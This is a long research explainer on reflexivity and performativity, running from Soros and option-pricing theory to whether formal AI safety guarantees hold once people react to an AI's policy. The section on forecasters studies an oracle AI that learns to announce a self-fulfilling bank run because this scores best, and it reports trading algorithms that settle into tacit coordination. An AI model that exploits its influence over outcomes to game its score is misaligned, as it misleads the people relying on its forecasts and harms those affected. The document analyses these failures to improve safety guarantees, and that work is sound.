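### Soros's equations

In 1987 Soros wrote the loop as a pair of equations:

y = f(x)

x = φ(y)

Here x is the situation, y is people's view of it, f is the cognitive function and φ is the manipulative function. *Mathematical analysis of Soros's theory of reflexivity* (Kwong, 2009) treats the two functions as steps in time, so that a situation produces a view, which produces the next situation. As with retraining, the system settles at a nearby fixed point if reactions are weak enough, meaning here that the product of the slopes of f and φ at that point has an absolute value below 1. The equations therefore allow equilibria, although Soros doubts the concept.

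We can apply this to the case Soros considers simplest, a property boom. Lenders assume that the value of a house doesn't depend on how easily people can borrow. Suppose that buyers have savings of $20,000 and bid as much as they can, and that banks lend 80% of last year's price:

loan = 0.8 × last year's price

price = 20,000 + loan

The fixed point is $100,000, and the slopes multiply to 0.8, so prices return to it. If banks decide that lending 90% of a house's price is safe, the fixed point becomes $200,000. Prices climb for years, few borrowers default, and the decision looks wise. If the banks then go back to 80%, prices fall towards $100,000, and some borrowers owe nearly $180,000 on their houses.

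In that example the bust comes from a change in the banks' rule, but a fixed rule can also produce one. Suppose banks lend 80%, plus one percentage point for every 1% that prices rose in the previous year, or minus one for every 1% they fell. If the price happens to rise from $100,000 to $105,000, it climbs to about $112,000 over the next three years, then falls to about $90,000 before it recovers.

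Anyone who knew this rule could predict both the boom and the bust, so this part of Soros's theory fits easily into a formal model. But bankers may abandon the rule halfway through, perhaps because of the boom itself, and that is harder to model. Kwong leaves open how to find f and φ in a real market.

### What the theory adds

Soros exaggerates when he says that economists have studiously ignored reflexivity. Models with rational expectations include a loop between beliefs and outcomes, and in Diamond and Dybvig's model a sound bank fails because depositors expect it to. In 1997 Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and John Moore published a model in which land prices determine how much firms can borrow, and borrowing affects land prices, even though the people in the model make no systematic mistakes. According to The New York Review of Books, Victorian economists such as John Stuart Mill and Alfred Marshall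 would also have recognised the booms and busts Soros describes.

Models of learning include mistaken people whose forecasts affect prices. Soros adds that wrong prices can change the assets themselves, as when the conglomerate used its overpriced shares to raise its earnings per share. He criticises behavioural economists for studying why people misprice assets but not the effects of the mispricing. More radically, he claims that people's way of thinking changes in ways no model can specify beforehand.

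Soros's definitions are less careful than his examples. He defines positive feedback as a process that drives people's views and reality further apart, but a self-reinforcing process can also bring them together. When Merton's depositors believed a false rumour, their withdrawals made it true. In the laboratory markets, too, forecasts could be almost exactly right while the price was far from equilibrium. People in a bubble may therefore not see growing errors in their short-term forecasts that would warn them.

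Soros offers his trading record as evidence for the theory. The record is impressive, but it doesn't show how much of his success came from the theory and how much from his skill in applying it. By his own account, he judged the direction of the markets correctly in 2008 but lost money by taking positions that were too large.

### The 2013 symposium

The *Journal of Economic Methodology* devoted a special issue to Soros's theory, in which 18 scholars responded to him, according to INET Oxford. Roman Frydman and Michael Goldberg came closest to his view of uncertainty. In *Change and Expectations in Macroeconomic Models* (2012), they had already objected to "fully predetermined" models, which fix in advance every possible change and its probability. A model that switches between calm and panic with known odds is still of this type, because its author has to list both states beforehand. An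 economist in 1960 could not have listed forms of trading that nobody had yet invented. Their symposium article, *Fallibility in formal macroeconomics and finance theory* (2013), uses a simple algebraic example to argue that existing models represent people's errors but leave out Knightian uncertainty.

Frydman and Goldberg still use mathematics, but their alternative, imperfect knowledge economics, makes qualitative predictions that hold only under certain conditions. For example, a model might predict that a currency will keep rising while traders revise their forecasts gradually, but not when they will stop revising them that way. Frydman and Goldberg report that a model of this kind explained swings in currency markets significantly better than rational expectations models did. But such predictions are harder to refute, because nobody knows in advance when their conditions will stop holding.

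Davis (2013) argues in *Soros's Reflexivity Concept in a Complex World* that acting also changes what people want. A trader might learn in a crash that they can tolerate less risk than they thought. Standard models usually take such preferences as given, and Davis thinks a full account would have to combine changing preferences with changing forecasts. He notes that economists have made more progress with forecasts. For example, William Brock and Cars Hommes built models in which traders switch to whichever forecasting rule has worked better, and this switching can produce bubbles and crashes.

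Davis is less convincing on statistics. He argues that reflexivity could give share prices a Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so frequent that it has no mean or variance. The average of a thousand draws from it is as unpredictable as a single draw. He thinks this would undermine the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices reflect all available information. But that theory doesn't require normally distributed price changes, and extreme changes could come from extreme news as well as from reflexivity. Eugene Fama, the theory's best-known defender, documented frequent extreme changes in the 1960s.

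Beinhocker (2013), in *Reflexivity, complexity, and the nature of social science*, defines a reflexive system more exactly. It contains agents that have goals, observe their surroundings and use an internal model to act on them. A thermostat loosely fits this description, so he adds two conditions that together make learning possible but difficult. The agents must revise their internal models, and the system must be complex, with many different agents interacting and effects out of proportion to their causes.

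Beinhocker counts some systems without people as reflexive, including an evolving forest and perhaps a market of trading robots. He even includes a single bacterium swimming towards sugar, which is hard to reconcile with his requirement of many interacting agents. He also separates forecasting from scientific prediction. Biologists can't forecast which species will evolve, but Darwin's theory predicted that very old rocks would contain fossils, and researchers later found them. Similarly, a theory of bubbles could predict their typical phases without forecasting their dates.

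Soros proposed that social science should have its own methods and standards. Another contributor, who also counted Popper as his mentor, objected that reflexivity may not be exclusive to social science and may not need its own method. Soros's trading supports the objection, since he says he makes conjectures and exposes them to refutation by the market. In a postscript, Soros conceded that his proposal could do more harm than good in the long term and agreed with Beinhocker that there is a spectrum between physical and social systems.

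### A formula for option prices

The best-documented case of a model changing its own subject began in 1973, when Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published their theory of option prices and the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened. They argued that a trader can copy a call option, which is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, by borrowing money and buying some of the shares, so the option should cost what the copy costs.

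Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $120 or $80 next month, and that borrowing is free. An option to buy the share for $100 next month will then be worth either $20 or nothing. A trader who borrows $40 and adds $10 to buy half a share will also have $20 or nothing after repaying the loan, so the option should cost $10. If it sells for $12, traders can sell options, put $10 from each sale into the half-share trade, and keep $2 without risk. Their selling pushes the option's price down towards $10.

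With many tiny price movements instead of one large one, the same reasoning leads to

C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

C is the price of an option to buy a share that pays no dividends, where the owner can use the option only on its last day. S is the share price, K is the price at which the owner may buy, T is the time left in years, r is the interest rate and N(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below d. The volatility σ measures how much the share price moves, and is the only input that traders can't look up.

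In *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his colleague Yuval Millo traced how traders used the Black-Scholes option-pricing model. Black sold sheets of calculated prices that traders could carry onto the exchange floor and use to find mispriced options. MacKenzie and Millo concluded that the model succeeded because traders used it this way and markets changed to fit its assumptions more closely, not because it had discovered an existing pattern. According to *Do Economists Make Markets?*, a CFA Institute book review, MacKenzie cites studies showing that the model corrected earlier overpricing and reports that prices came to match it more closely.

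In *Is Economics Performative?*, MacKenzie (2006) examines what it means for economics to change the world it describes. He uses *Barnesian performativity*, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, for cases where using a theory makes the economy more like the theory, and *counterperformativity* for cases where using it makes the economy less like the theory.

### The crash of October 1987

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6%. If volatility is 20% a year, a typical daily movement is about 1.3%, so the fall was roughly 18 times that. The formula assumes a normal distribution, under which a fall that large is practically impossible.

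Option prices have departed from the formula ever since. Economists test the formula by calculating the volatility that would make it match each option's market price. If the formula is right, options on the same shares with the same expiry date should all give the same volatility. Options on the main American share index nearly did before the crash, but since then those that pay out only after a large fall have given much higher volatilities.

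The difference in price can be large. Ignoring interest, the formula values a three-month option to sell a $100 share for $80 at about 4 cents if volatility is 20%, and about 40 cents if it is 30%. Traders who had seen the crash wanted far more than the formula's price for this kind of insurance.

MacKenzie suggests that option theory may have contributed to the crash through portfolio insurance. Many large investors copied the protection that options give, rather than buying options, by selling shares or contracts linked to share prices whenever the market fell. If each 1% fall leads them to sell enough to cause a further 0.5% fall, bad news that would have lowered prices by 5% lowers them by 5/(1 − 0.5) = 10%. If the further fall is 0.8%, the total is 25%. The theory assumed that a trader's sales don't move the price, but the combined sales of many traders following it do.

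Portfolio insurers sold heavily that day, but markets fell by similar amounts in countries where few investors used the technique, so the crash might have happened without portfolio insurance. The departure from the formula is therefore weaker evidence of counterperformativity than of a change in traders' expectations after the crash, for which it is good evidence.

### Whether prices fitted for other reasons

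Prices could also have moved towards the formula because it was roughly right. If an influential economist had announced that the $10 option was worth $15, traders who ignored the announcement could have made money by selling the option and buying the copy. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, notes that MacKenzie distinguishes his thesis from the crude claim that any formula could have come true. Healy worries instead that the thesis could become uninteresting, because people make markets, so every economic theory that anyone uses is "performed" in a weak sense.

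Evidence from before 1973 supports the sceptics. Lyndon Moore and Steve Juh studied similar contracts traded in Johannesburg in the early twentieth century and found that prices were fairly close to those the formula would have given. Espen Haug and Nassim Taleb argue that option traders have long relied on rules of thumb and hedging, and never needed the formula. Cheaper trading after 1973 could also have brought prices closer to the cost of copying an option, whether or not traders knew the theory. MacKenzie's account of traders carrying price sheets shows that many of them used the formula, but nobody can observe what prices on the same exchange would have been without it.

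Other critics object to the concept. Maki, in *Saving Austin from MacKenzie*, argues that MacKenzie misuses a term from the philosopher J. L. Austin. Saying "I promise" is itself making a promise, whereas publishing a formula changes prices only if traders use it, which is ordinary cause and effect. This is a fair point about the word, but it does not settle how large the effect was. *Questioning the performativity thesis* (2009) examines the auctions that the US Federal Communications Commission designed with economists' help and concludes that they did not make auction theory true in any meaningful way.

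### Traders who share a model

Portfolio insurance was risky because many investors followed the same rule, and something similar seems to have happened in August 2007. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a simple computerised strategy that bought shares that had recently done badly and sold those that had done well. It lost almost 7% in three days and regained most of this the next day, while the market as a whole moved much less. They inferred that a large fund had sold its holdings quickly, which hurt other funds with similar strategies and forced some of them to sell too. The rapid recovery fits this explanation, but they did not have the funds' trading records.

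Recent research on AI traders relies largely on simulations. In 2025, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji reported on simulated markets in which algorithms learned to trade by trial and error. The algorithms came to trade less aggressively on their information without communicating with each other, which raised their profits and made prices less informative. In some conditions this happened because they all learned with the same bias. An algorithm that traded aggressively and lost money through bad luck tended not to trade aggressively again.

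Also in 2025, Alejandro Lopez-Lira let language models trade with one another in a simulated share market. The models followed the strategies in their instructions, and the market produced bubbles as well as sensible prices. He warned that if many traders used similar models, they might respond to news in the same way and destabilise prices. These studies show that shared methods can move prices, but not how often they do in real markets. Measuring that would require knowing which model was behind each trade, which an exchange's public record of prices and volumes doesn't include.

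## Whether an AI makes a verified social model false by acting on it

Portfolio insurers relied on a theory in which their own sales did not move prices. An AI that acts on a verified model of a town or a market could make the same mistake on a larger scale. This suggests a general argument against formal guarantees about social outcomes:

1. A safety guarantee is a theorem about a world model.
2. Engineers fitted the model to people's behaviour under earlier regimes.
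3. The AI's policy is a new regime.
4. People notice the new regime and change what they do.
5. So the model becomes false, and the guarantee lapses, once the AI acts on it.

This is the Lucas critique with an AI in place of the government.

### Testing the premises

A guarantee is relative to a model almost by definition. The only exception Dalrymple and colleagues list is a specification that holds in every possible world, which needs no world model. A limit on flood losses can't hold in every possible world, because in some of them everyone builds on the riverbank.

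Engineers could build a model from theory or experiments instead of fitting it to old behaviour. But Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people can write accurate enough models by hand for an AI that deals directly with human users or the world economy. Developers would then have to learn the model from data, and many machine learning methods are prone to making wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations.

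Whether the AI's policy amounts to a new regime depends partly on its scale. Suppose 1,100 cars an hour are heading for a road that can carry 1,000, and an assistant advises drivers to take a side street with room for 200 more. If 5% follow the advice, 55 cars switch and everyone gains a little. If 30% follow it, 330 cars switch and the side street jams. A model fitted when few drivers had the assistant would be wrong about the side street once many had it.

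In September 2026, OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion. One company's models can therefore reach enough people to matter, but those people may not act on the same advice at the same time. A model that helps a billion people with unrelated tasks may affect any one market less than a pricing program that serves a few large landlords. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues say they expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and they advise developers to assume that the data will shift.

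People can respond to an AI's policy without knowing that an AI is in charge. In the flood-defence example, they only need to see that the streets stay dry. How fast they respond is harder to predict, and different groups may notice at different times. After the Federal Reserve changed its policy in 1979, for instance, bond investors seem to have reacted well before the people who set prices and wages.

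The conclusion follows from the four premises only if the model leaves out people's reaction to the AI's policy.

### The flood-defence calculation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that average flood damage in the town, in millions of dollars a year, is

damage = 10 − u + c × expected u

In this model, u is the level of protection the AI provides, and expected u is the level residents expected when they decided where to build. The constant c is the damage their building adds per unit of expected protection. The safety specification requires damage to be at most 4.

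The engineers test higher levels of protection for short periods without telling anyone. Residents still expect u = 0, so each unit of protection lowers damage by 1. The engineers therefore put damage = 10 − u in the world model, and the verifier proves that u = 6 meets the specification. The trial data are accurate and the proof is correct.

The AI then provides u = 6 every year, and residents come to expect it. If c is 0.8, damage becomes

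10 − 6 + 0.8 × 6 = 8.8

which is more than twice the limit. This could take years to show. If residents correct a fifth of the error in their expectations each year, damage is 4 in the first year, about 5 in the second and 8.3 after ten years. A one-year pilot would have found nothing wrong.

Now suppose that the engineers include the reaction. Once residents expect the protection they get, damage is 10 − (1 − c)u. With c = 0.8, this is 10 − 0.2u, so the AI needs u = 30 to bring damage down to 4. That is five times the level the trials suggested, and the town may not be able to afford it. (The formula is too simple to describe a sudden jump to 30, since damage would be negative until residents reacted.)

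If c is 1.2, damage is 10 + 0.2u, so more protection increases the damage. No level of protection meets the specification, so a verifier with the right model would not certify any.

| Value of c | Damage at u = 6, once expected | Protection needed for damage of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 8.2 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 8.8 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 9.4 | 60 |
| 1.2 | 11.2 | no level is enough |

The required protection is very sensitive to c. If the engineers believe c is 0.8 but it is really 0.9, the AI will provide 30 and damage will be 7. The secret trials can't help them estimate c, because expected protection was zero throughout. They would have to announce a change and wait for people to build.

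Acting on a model therefore refutes it if the model omits people's reaction. The formula with the correct c remains true however long the AI acts on it, just as a correct public forecast remains true after people read it. The self-invalidation argument shows that a guarantee is unreliable if nobody has checked how people will respond to the policy, but it doesn't rule out all guarantees about people.

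### How much building real flood defences attract

The comparison of American levee systems found that building sped up more on protected land than around it, which suggests that c is above zero. It doesn't show whether c is above 1, because it measured building rather than damage, and a new house on raised ground adds much less to c than one in a hollow.

In New Orleans, planners did foresee the reaction. After Hurricane Betsy flooded parts of the city in 1965, Congress approved a system of levees. The planning scholar Raymond Burby reported in 2006 that the Army Corps of Engineers had attributed roughly four-fifths of the project's claimed benefits to new development on the protected land. The Corps thus counted the extra building as a gain. Much of that land flooded during Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The extra building made the losses larger, but some floodwalls also failed because of design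 errors, so the losses can't be used to estimate c.

In the Netherlands, strong defences and dense building have coexisted for decades. The Dutch strengthened their defences after a sea flood killed more than 1,800 people in 1953. Millions of people now live behind them, and the country hasn't had a comparable sea flood since. This is encouraging, but it can't rule out a high c either. If the defences are built to fail less than once in a thousand years, we would expect seventy years without such a flood whether the eventual one would be moderate or ruinous.

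The evidence is good enough to reject a world model with c = 0, but not to choose between 0.7 and 0.9. In the example, the amount of protection the town needs differs by a factor of three between those two values.

### Other AIs and unprecedented reactions

Residents take years to build houses, but another AI could react within minutes. Suppose that two towns face each other across a river, and that each has an AI in charge of its levees. A higher levee on one bank pushes water towards the other, so that

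damage = 10 − own levee + 0.5 × other town's levee

Each verifier proves that a levee of height 6 keeps damage in its town at 4 if the other town has no levee. When both AIs build to 6, damage in each town is 7. Both theorems are still true, but each AI has made the other's assumption false. If the AIs keep adjusting, both levees settle at a height of 12, where damage is 4 again. If each unit of levee height added 1 or more to the other town's damage, instead of 0.5, the AIs would keep raising the levees and the two towns would never both meet the specification.

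Something like this may already have happened with prices. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations, using price patterns to infer which ones had adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose if both adopted it but not if only one did, and the rise began about a year after adoption. Some of the inferences about adoption may be wrong. If they are broadly right, a model fitted only to markets where one station had adopted the software, or only to the first few months after adoption, would not have predicted the rise.

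In one respect, AIs are easier to model than people. Engineers can run a copy of the other town's AI and see how it responds to any levee height, which they can't do with residents. But the other town has to share its software, and the engineers have to repeat the test whenever the town updates it.

Reactions without precedent are harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest learning a range of theories from data and weighting them by how well they fit. If residents react in a way none of the theories includes, this method gives their reaction no weight. Engineers could reserve some probability for reactions outside these theories, but they would then have to decide how much damage those reactions could do.

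If the engineers instead check a whole set of possible behaviours, as Dalrymple and colleagues prefer for people, they have to choose a range of values for c. If the range runs from 0 to 1.2, no policy passes. If it stops at 0.9, u = 60 passes, but the engineers can't use the proof to justify stopping there.

### Forecasters that choose the outcome

An *oracle* is an AI that answers questions but takes no other action. Researchers have proposed oracles as a safer kind of AI, but an oracle's forecasts can still change what happens. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it publishes a probability p, readers react and the actual probability becomes

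f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true. Suppose that training rewards the AI for a low expected squared error, taking account of how readers react:

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

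The AI gets its best score by announcing that a run is certain. This slightly overstates the probability, but the announcement makes a run very likely, and a nearly certain event is easy to predict. The AI can choose this forecast without wanting the bank to fail. A logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, gives a similar result, with the best forecast at about 97%.

Squared error and the logarithmic score are both *strictly proper*: an honest forecast scores best when forecasts don't affect outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for any strictly proper score, people can react in ways that keep the best-scoring forecast from being a fixed point, even if reactions are weak and there is only one fixed point. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. For yes-or-no questions, they can design scores that bring the best-scoring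 forecast as close to a fixed point as they like, provided that the forecast's influence is bounded. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

These results apply to an AI that learns to exploit its own influence. Oesterheld and colleagues find that an AI ends up at or near a fixed point if developers instead keep refitting it to past data. In the bank example, its prediction would settle at 10% if it started below 60%, and at 90% if it started above. The AI would have no incentive to cause a run, but it could still cause one.

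A good track record wouldn't reveal the problem. If the AI announces a 90% chance of a run for many similar banks and 90% of them suffer runs, it looks like an excellent forecaster. Perdomo points out that someone who saw only such forecasts and outcomes might conclude that the forecaster had no influence.

Stuart Armstrong proposed *counterfactual oracles* to remove an AI's incentive to consider how readers will react to its forecasts. On a few randomly chosen occasions, nobody sees the AI's answer, and developers score the AI only on those occasions. It therefore learns to forecast what would happen if nobody read the forecast.

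Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that a forecast that assumes nobody will read it describes the wrong world, since reading it makes that assumption false. If the chance of a bank run is 20% without a forecast, publishing 20% lowers the chance to 15.8%. The objection is good if depositors want to know what will happen, but weaker if the reader is deciding whether to intervene. A health agency, for example, often wants to know how many people would die if nobody responded, even though it intends to respond.

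Heitzig worries less about the oracle's influence than about its freedom to choose between self-fulfilling answers. To remove that freedom, he proposes a fixed rule under which the oracle reports a range instead of a single number. It must report the smallest range that stays correct even if readers narrow it down and act on part of it. For simple questions, if reactions are regular enough, the range extends from the probability without any answer to the fixed point that repeated correction would reach from there. If the chance of a run is 20% without a forecast, the oracle reports 10% to 20%. If the public is already nervous and the chance is 70%, it reports 70% to 90%.

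In the second case, the rule seems too passive. A forecast of 10% would also have come true, and nearly everyone would prefer it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a design in which, if several forecasts would come true, a separate part of the system chooses between them by explicit criteria that people can audit. Someone still has to decide which outcome is best, but must do so openly. Training must not select the predictor itself for its effects on the world, so developers may not even choose between saved versions by their errors after deployment. Both proposals also require knowing how readers would react to unpublished forecasts, and Heitzig's requires this for ranges as well as single numbers.

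### The dispute over proofs about social systems

In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro claimed that formal systems can precisely model physical, digital and social systems. Critics of formal verification reply that a proof covers only the symbols in the model. For example, NASA's engineers formally checked software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, which ruled out certain programming errors but not a failed landing. The critics consider people even harder to model. To prove that a chatbot's answer won't spread misinformation, developers would have to know who will read it, where they will repost it and how others will interpret it.

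Defenders answer that they want to prove narrower claims. A machine that makes DNA could refuse any sequence without a valid digital signature, and proving that it does so requires no model of the human body. They add that a guarantee can be a bound on a probability instead of a certainty. The critics respond that a guarantee is of little use if it allows a 1% chance of producing a dangerous virus.

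The two sides also disagree about how much safety depends on engineering. In 2024, a container ship lost power and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, destroying it. Defenders see this as a failure that verified designs and trustworthy maintenance records could help prevent. Sceptics point out that managers cut corners and crews ignore manuals, so a proof about the design addresses only one cause of such accidents.

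The defenders are right about the DNA machine, because its specification concerns the machine itself. But their reply doesn't help with flood losses or bank runs, where the specification concerns outcomes that depend partly on people's choices. Dalrymple and colleagues would combine strong models of the engineering with weaker models of people in a single system. This is sensible, but the combined guarantee can't be much stronger than its weakest part. If the gates have a 99.99% chance of working as modelled, but the model of the residents has a 90% chance of being right, the guarantee for the town is about 90%.

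Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has moved its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme away from such cases. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids and supply chains, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI had advanced faster than he had expected, and that he no longer thought it worth paying a dedicated team to develop abilities that ordinary AI models would soon have. Ammann, his successor, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

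ARIA also cancelled a planned call for projects on physical systems. In 2026, Ammann's programme was instead funding eight projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA made these changes for unrelated reasons, including the urgency of defending against AI-assisted cyberattacks, so they are not evidence that social models can't be verified. But they mean that one of the best-funded efforts in the field is unlikely to test the question soon.

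It may have come closest with a project on pharmaceutical supply chains, which Ammann's programme funded before the change. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of supply chains. Interviews can show how buyers and suppliers behave now, and perhaps how they expect to respond to an AI that manages stock, but only a trial that the buyers and suppliers know about can show how they will respond.

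For epidemiology and macroeconomics, Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check models for consistency instead of correctness. A consistency check could catch a model that assumes different levels of protection in different equations. The engineers could not use it to choose between flood models, because damage = 10 − u is as consistent as the formula that includes people's reaction, and both fit the secret trials perfectly.

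## Guarantees that allow for people's reactions

Secret trials can't show engineers how residents will respond to flood defences when residents know about them. A guarantee that still holds after people react requires either extra information about those reactions or a way to limit the harm if they are stronger than expected. Researchers have developed several methods for providing such guarantees, mostly for problems such as credit scoring, where an institution makes many similar decisions.

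### Checking the specification after people have adjusted

The most direct method is to put the AI's policy into the world model, work out what people will do once they expect it, and check that the specification holds at that fixed point. In the flood-defence example, the proof is then only as reliable as the engineers' estimate of c, the damage that residents' building adds per unit of expected protection.

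To estimate c, the engineers could announce protection in some towns but not others, wait for people to adjust, and compare the damage. Suppose yearly damage in each town also varies at random, with a standard deviation of 1. If the protected towns get 2 units, the engineers need about 200 observations (each is one town for one year) from each group to estimate c with a standard error of 0.05. If the protected towns get 6 units, they need about 22 from each group.

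Larger changes are more informative, but they also lead more people to build on the plain. If c is above 1, the experiment will have raised the damage in every town it protected. Using real flood losses would also require far more data, since a few rare floods cause most of the damage.

The engineers can't avoid this by randomising households instead of towns. Kim and Perdomo can learn good decisions from randomised data because they assume that each person's outcome depends on the decision made about that person, not on the policy as a whole. This is reasonable for tutoring a pupil. But a levee protects everyone behind it, and whether a family builds there may depend on how many others do.

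There may also be no fixed point to check. Even if there is one, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that finding it can be "PPAD-hard" when reactions are too strong for the retraining theorem, meaning it is at least as hard as a class of problems, including finding equilibria in games, for which nobody knows a fast general method. The paper proposes drawing a model at random from a mixture, chosen so that no single model would have done better on average. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows that one stable model can replace the mixture under the restrictive conditions of the early work on retraining, so mixing matters most when reactions are strong or change abruptly.

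Mixing is less useful on a flood plain. The theory assumes that people respond to the model actually drawn, as a pupil might respond to a particular warning. A house lasts through many draws, so residents would respond to the odds of each model being drawn instead. A stable mixture can also contain dangerous policies, so the verifier would still have to check each one.

### Limiting how far behaviour can shift

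Engineers who can't predict people's reactions might still be able to limit their size. The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. If the probability of failure is at most p before deployment, and the distribution then moves by at most d in total variation, the probability of failure afterwards is at most

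p + d

Suppose p is 1%, and each 1% of decisions handed to the AI moves the distribution by at most 0.5 percentage points. If the AI makes 4% of the decisions, d is at most 2 points and the bound is 3%; if it makes half of them, the bound is 26%. A specification that allows a 5% chance of failure would limit the AI to 8% of decisions. The bound requires no theory of why people react, but like the case for modest interventions, it is useful only when the change is small.

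The hard part is knowing d. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) derives it for a bank that moves its credit cut-off. The move affects only applicants whose loan decision it changes. If they make up 4% of applicants, and getting a loan changes their chance of repaying by at most 10 percentage points, then d is at most 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 percentage points. This assumes that applicants don't change their credit scores in response to the new cut-off.

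The calculation works because the bank is asking about one applicant at a time, but a bank run depends on many people at once. Suppose each of 100 depositors independently has a 1% chance of acting differently because an AI runs the bank. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so the same reasoning shows only that d is at most 63 points.

A pilot can mislead too. In the traffic example, neither road jams when about 9% to 18% of drivers follow the assistant's advice. Engineers who ran pilots only in that range would see no harm from raising the share, but the side street jams as soon as the share passes 18%.

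Measuring a failure rate directly is slow when failures are rare. Suppose a town's yearly chance of failure rises from 1% to 3%. In 100 yearly observations, the engineers would expect three failures instead of one, but about one time in five they would still see one or none. If they could measure the new failure rate accurately, they would no longer need the bound.

### Handing over decisions in steps

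An institution can also start from a safe setting and give the AI more control as evidence comes in. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, developed a procedure for this. In their main example, a bank has a dial that runs from 1, where people review every application, to 0, where the system approves them all. The loss is the share of applicants whom the system approves and who then fall seriously behind on their payments. The bank may turn the dial down as long as

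loss on the latest data + sampling margin + τ × size of step ≤ limit

The first term uses the latest data to estimate the loss at the new setting. The last term allows for applicants' reactions to the change, and τ is the bank's guess at the most the loss could rise for each unit the dial moves.

Suppose the limit is 30% and τ is 1. The bank considers moving from 1 to 0.8, where its data give an estimated loss of 5%. With a sampling margin of 3 points and an allowance of 20 points for people's reactions, the total is 5 + 3 + 20 = 28%, so the bank may go ahead. It may not move straight to 0.7, because the allowance for reactions alone would be 30 points. After moving to 0.8, the bank collects new data that already include people's reactions to that setting. If these give an estimated loss of 15% at 0.7, the total for the next step is 15 + 3 + 10 = 28%, and the bank may move to 0.7.

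Li and colleagues prove that if τ is at least as large as the true sensitivity and each round has enough data, then with high probability the loss stays within the limit at every step. The procedure also ends at a setting that isn't much more cautious than necessary. They tested it on real credit records with a simulated reaction, in which applicants lowered their estimated risk by 30 percentage points if this would get them approved automatically. They set the limit at 30%, which is loose, but half the applicants in the data had fallen seriously behind on payments. The procedure kept losses within the limit when τ was large enough, and in some runs even when τ was smaller than the theorem requires.

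The researchers could calculate the true sensitivity because they had written the reaction themselves. They acknowledge that it is "typically unknown" and suggest estimating it from knowledge of the field. A bad guess does less harm when the steps are small. If the true sensitivity is 2 and the bank assumes 1, a step of 0.2 could raise the loss 20 points more than allowed, while a step of 0.02 could raise it only 2 points more.

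### How much data recalibration needs

Mahrous and Di Pietro study *conformal prediction*, a way of giving ranges that contain the true outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The forecaster makes the ranges wide enough to have covered 90% of outcomes in a separate set of data. If people react to the forecasts, the forecaster has to retrain until the predictions settle, then set the width using data from the final model. Let L be the most that the distribution can move, in total variation, per unit of change in the model. If L is below 1, the data needed for a given accuracy grow in proportion to

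1/(1 − L)²

which is 4 times the usual amount at L = 0.5 and 100 times at L = 0.9.

Suppose a forecast θ leads to a default rate of a + 0.9θ. The forecast that comes true is a/(1 − 0.9), or 10a. If a is 5%, the right forecast is 50%, and if a is 6%, it is 60%. A one-point error in a becomes a ten-point error in the forecast, and making an estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as much data.

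Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both the promised coverage and ranges that rule anything out. For example, each forecast might lead to a default rate 0.1 points above it in one world and 0.1 points below it in another. Repeatedly correcting the forecast would bring it near 100% in the first world and near 0% in the second, although the data from any single forecast look almost the same in both. For any amount of data, there are two worlds too similar to tell apart. The theorem concerns the worst case, so a method might still work for a particular bank. The theorem also doesn't contradict Perdomo's result that calibrated forecasts are always possible, because a calibrated forecast of 50% doesn't rule out either outcome.

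In a test on the same credit data, also with simulated reactions, ordinary 90% ranges covered far fewer than 90% of outcomes as reactions grew stronger. Mahrous and Di Pietro's method stayed close to 90%, partly because its ranges were wider. Their guarantee holds only on average over the whole population, so the ranges could still miss often for a small group. They suggest estimating L from pilot deployments, which has the same weakness as estimating d that way.

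All these methods assume that the new data show people's full reaction. In the flood-defence example, residents take ten years to complete nearly 90% of their reaction, so ten steps with that wait at each would take a century. When reactions are strong, it may help to change the model less often. In experiments by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, collecting more data between deployments worked better than deploying every update when reactions were strong, but worse when they were weak.

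### Policies that act over many steps

*Performative reinforcement learning* extends these ideas to an AI that makes a sequence of decisions and whose policy changes both its rewards and how the world responds to its actions. This setting is closer to that of a flood-defence AI than credit scoring is. However, Mandal (2026) notes in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* that the usual limits on how strongly the world reacts are hard to verify and can fail when other agents respond strategically.

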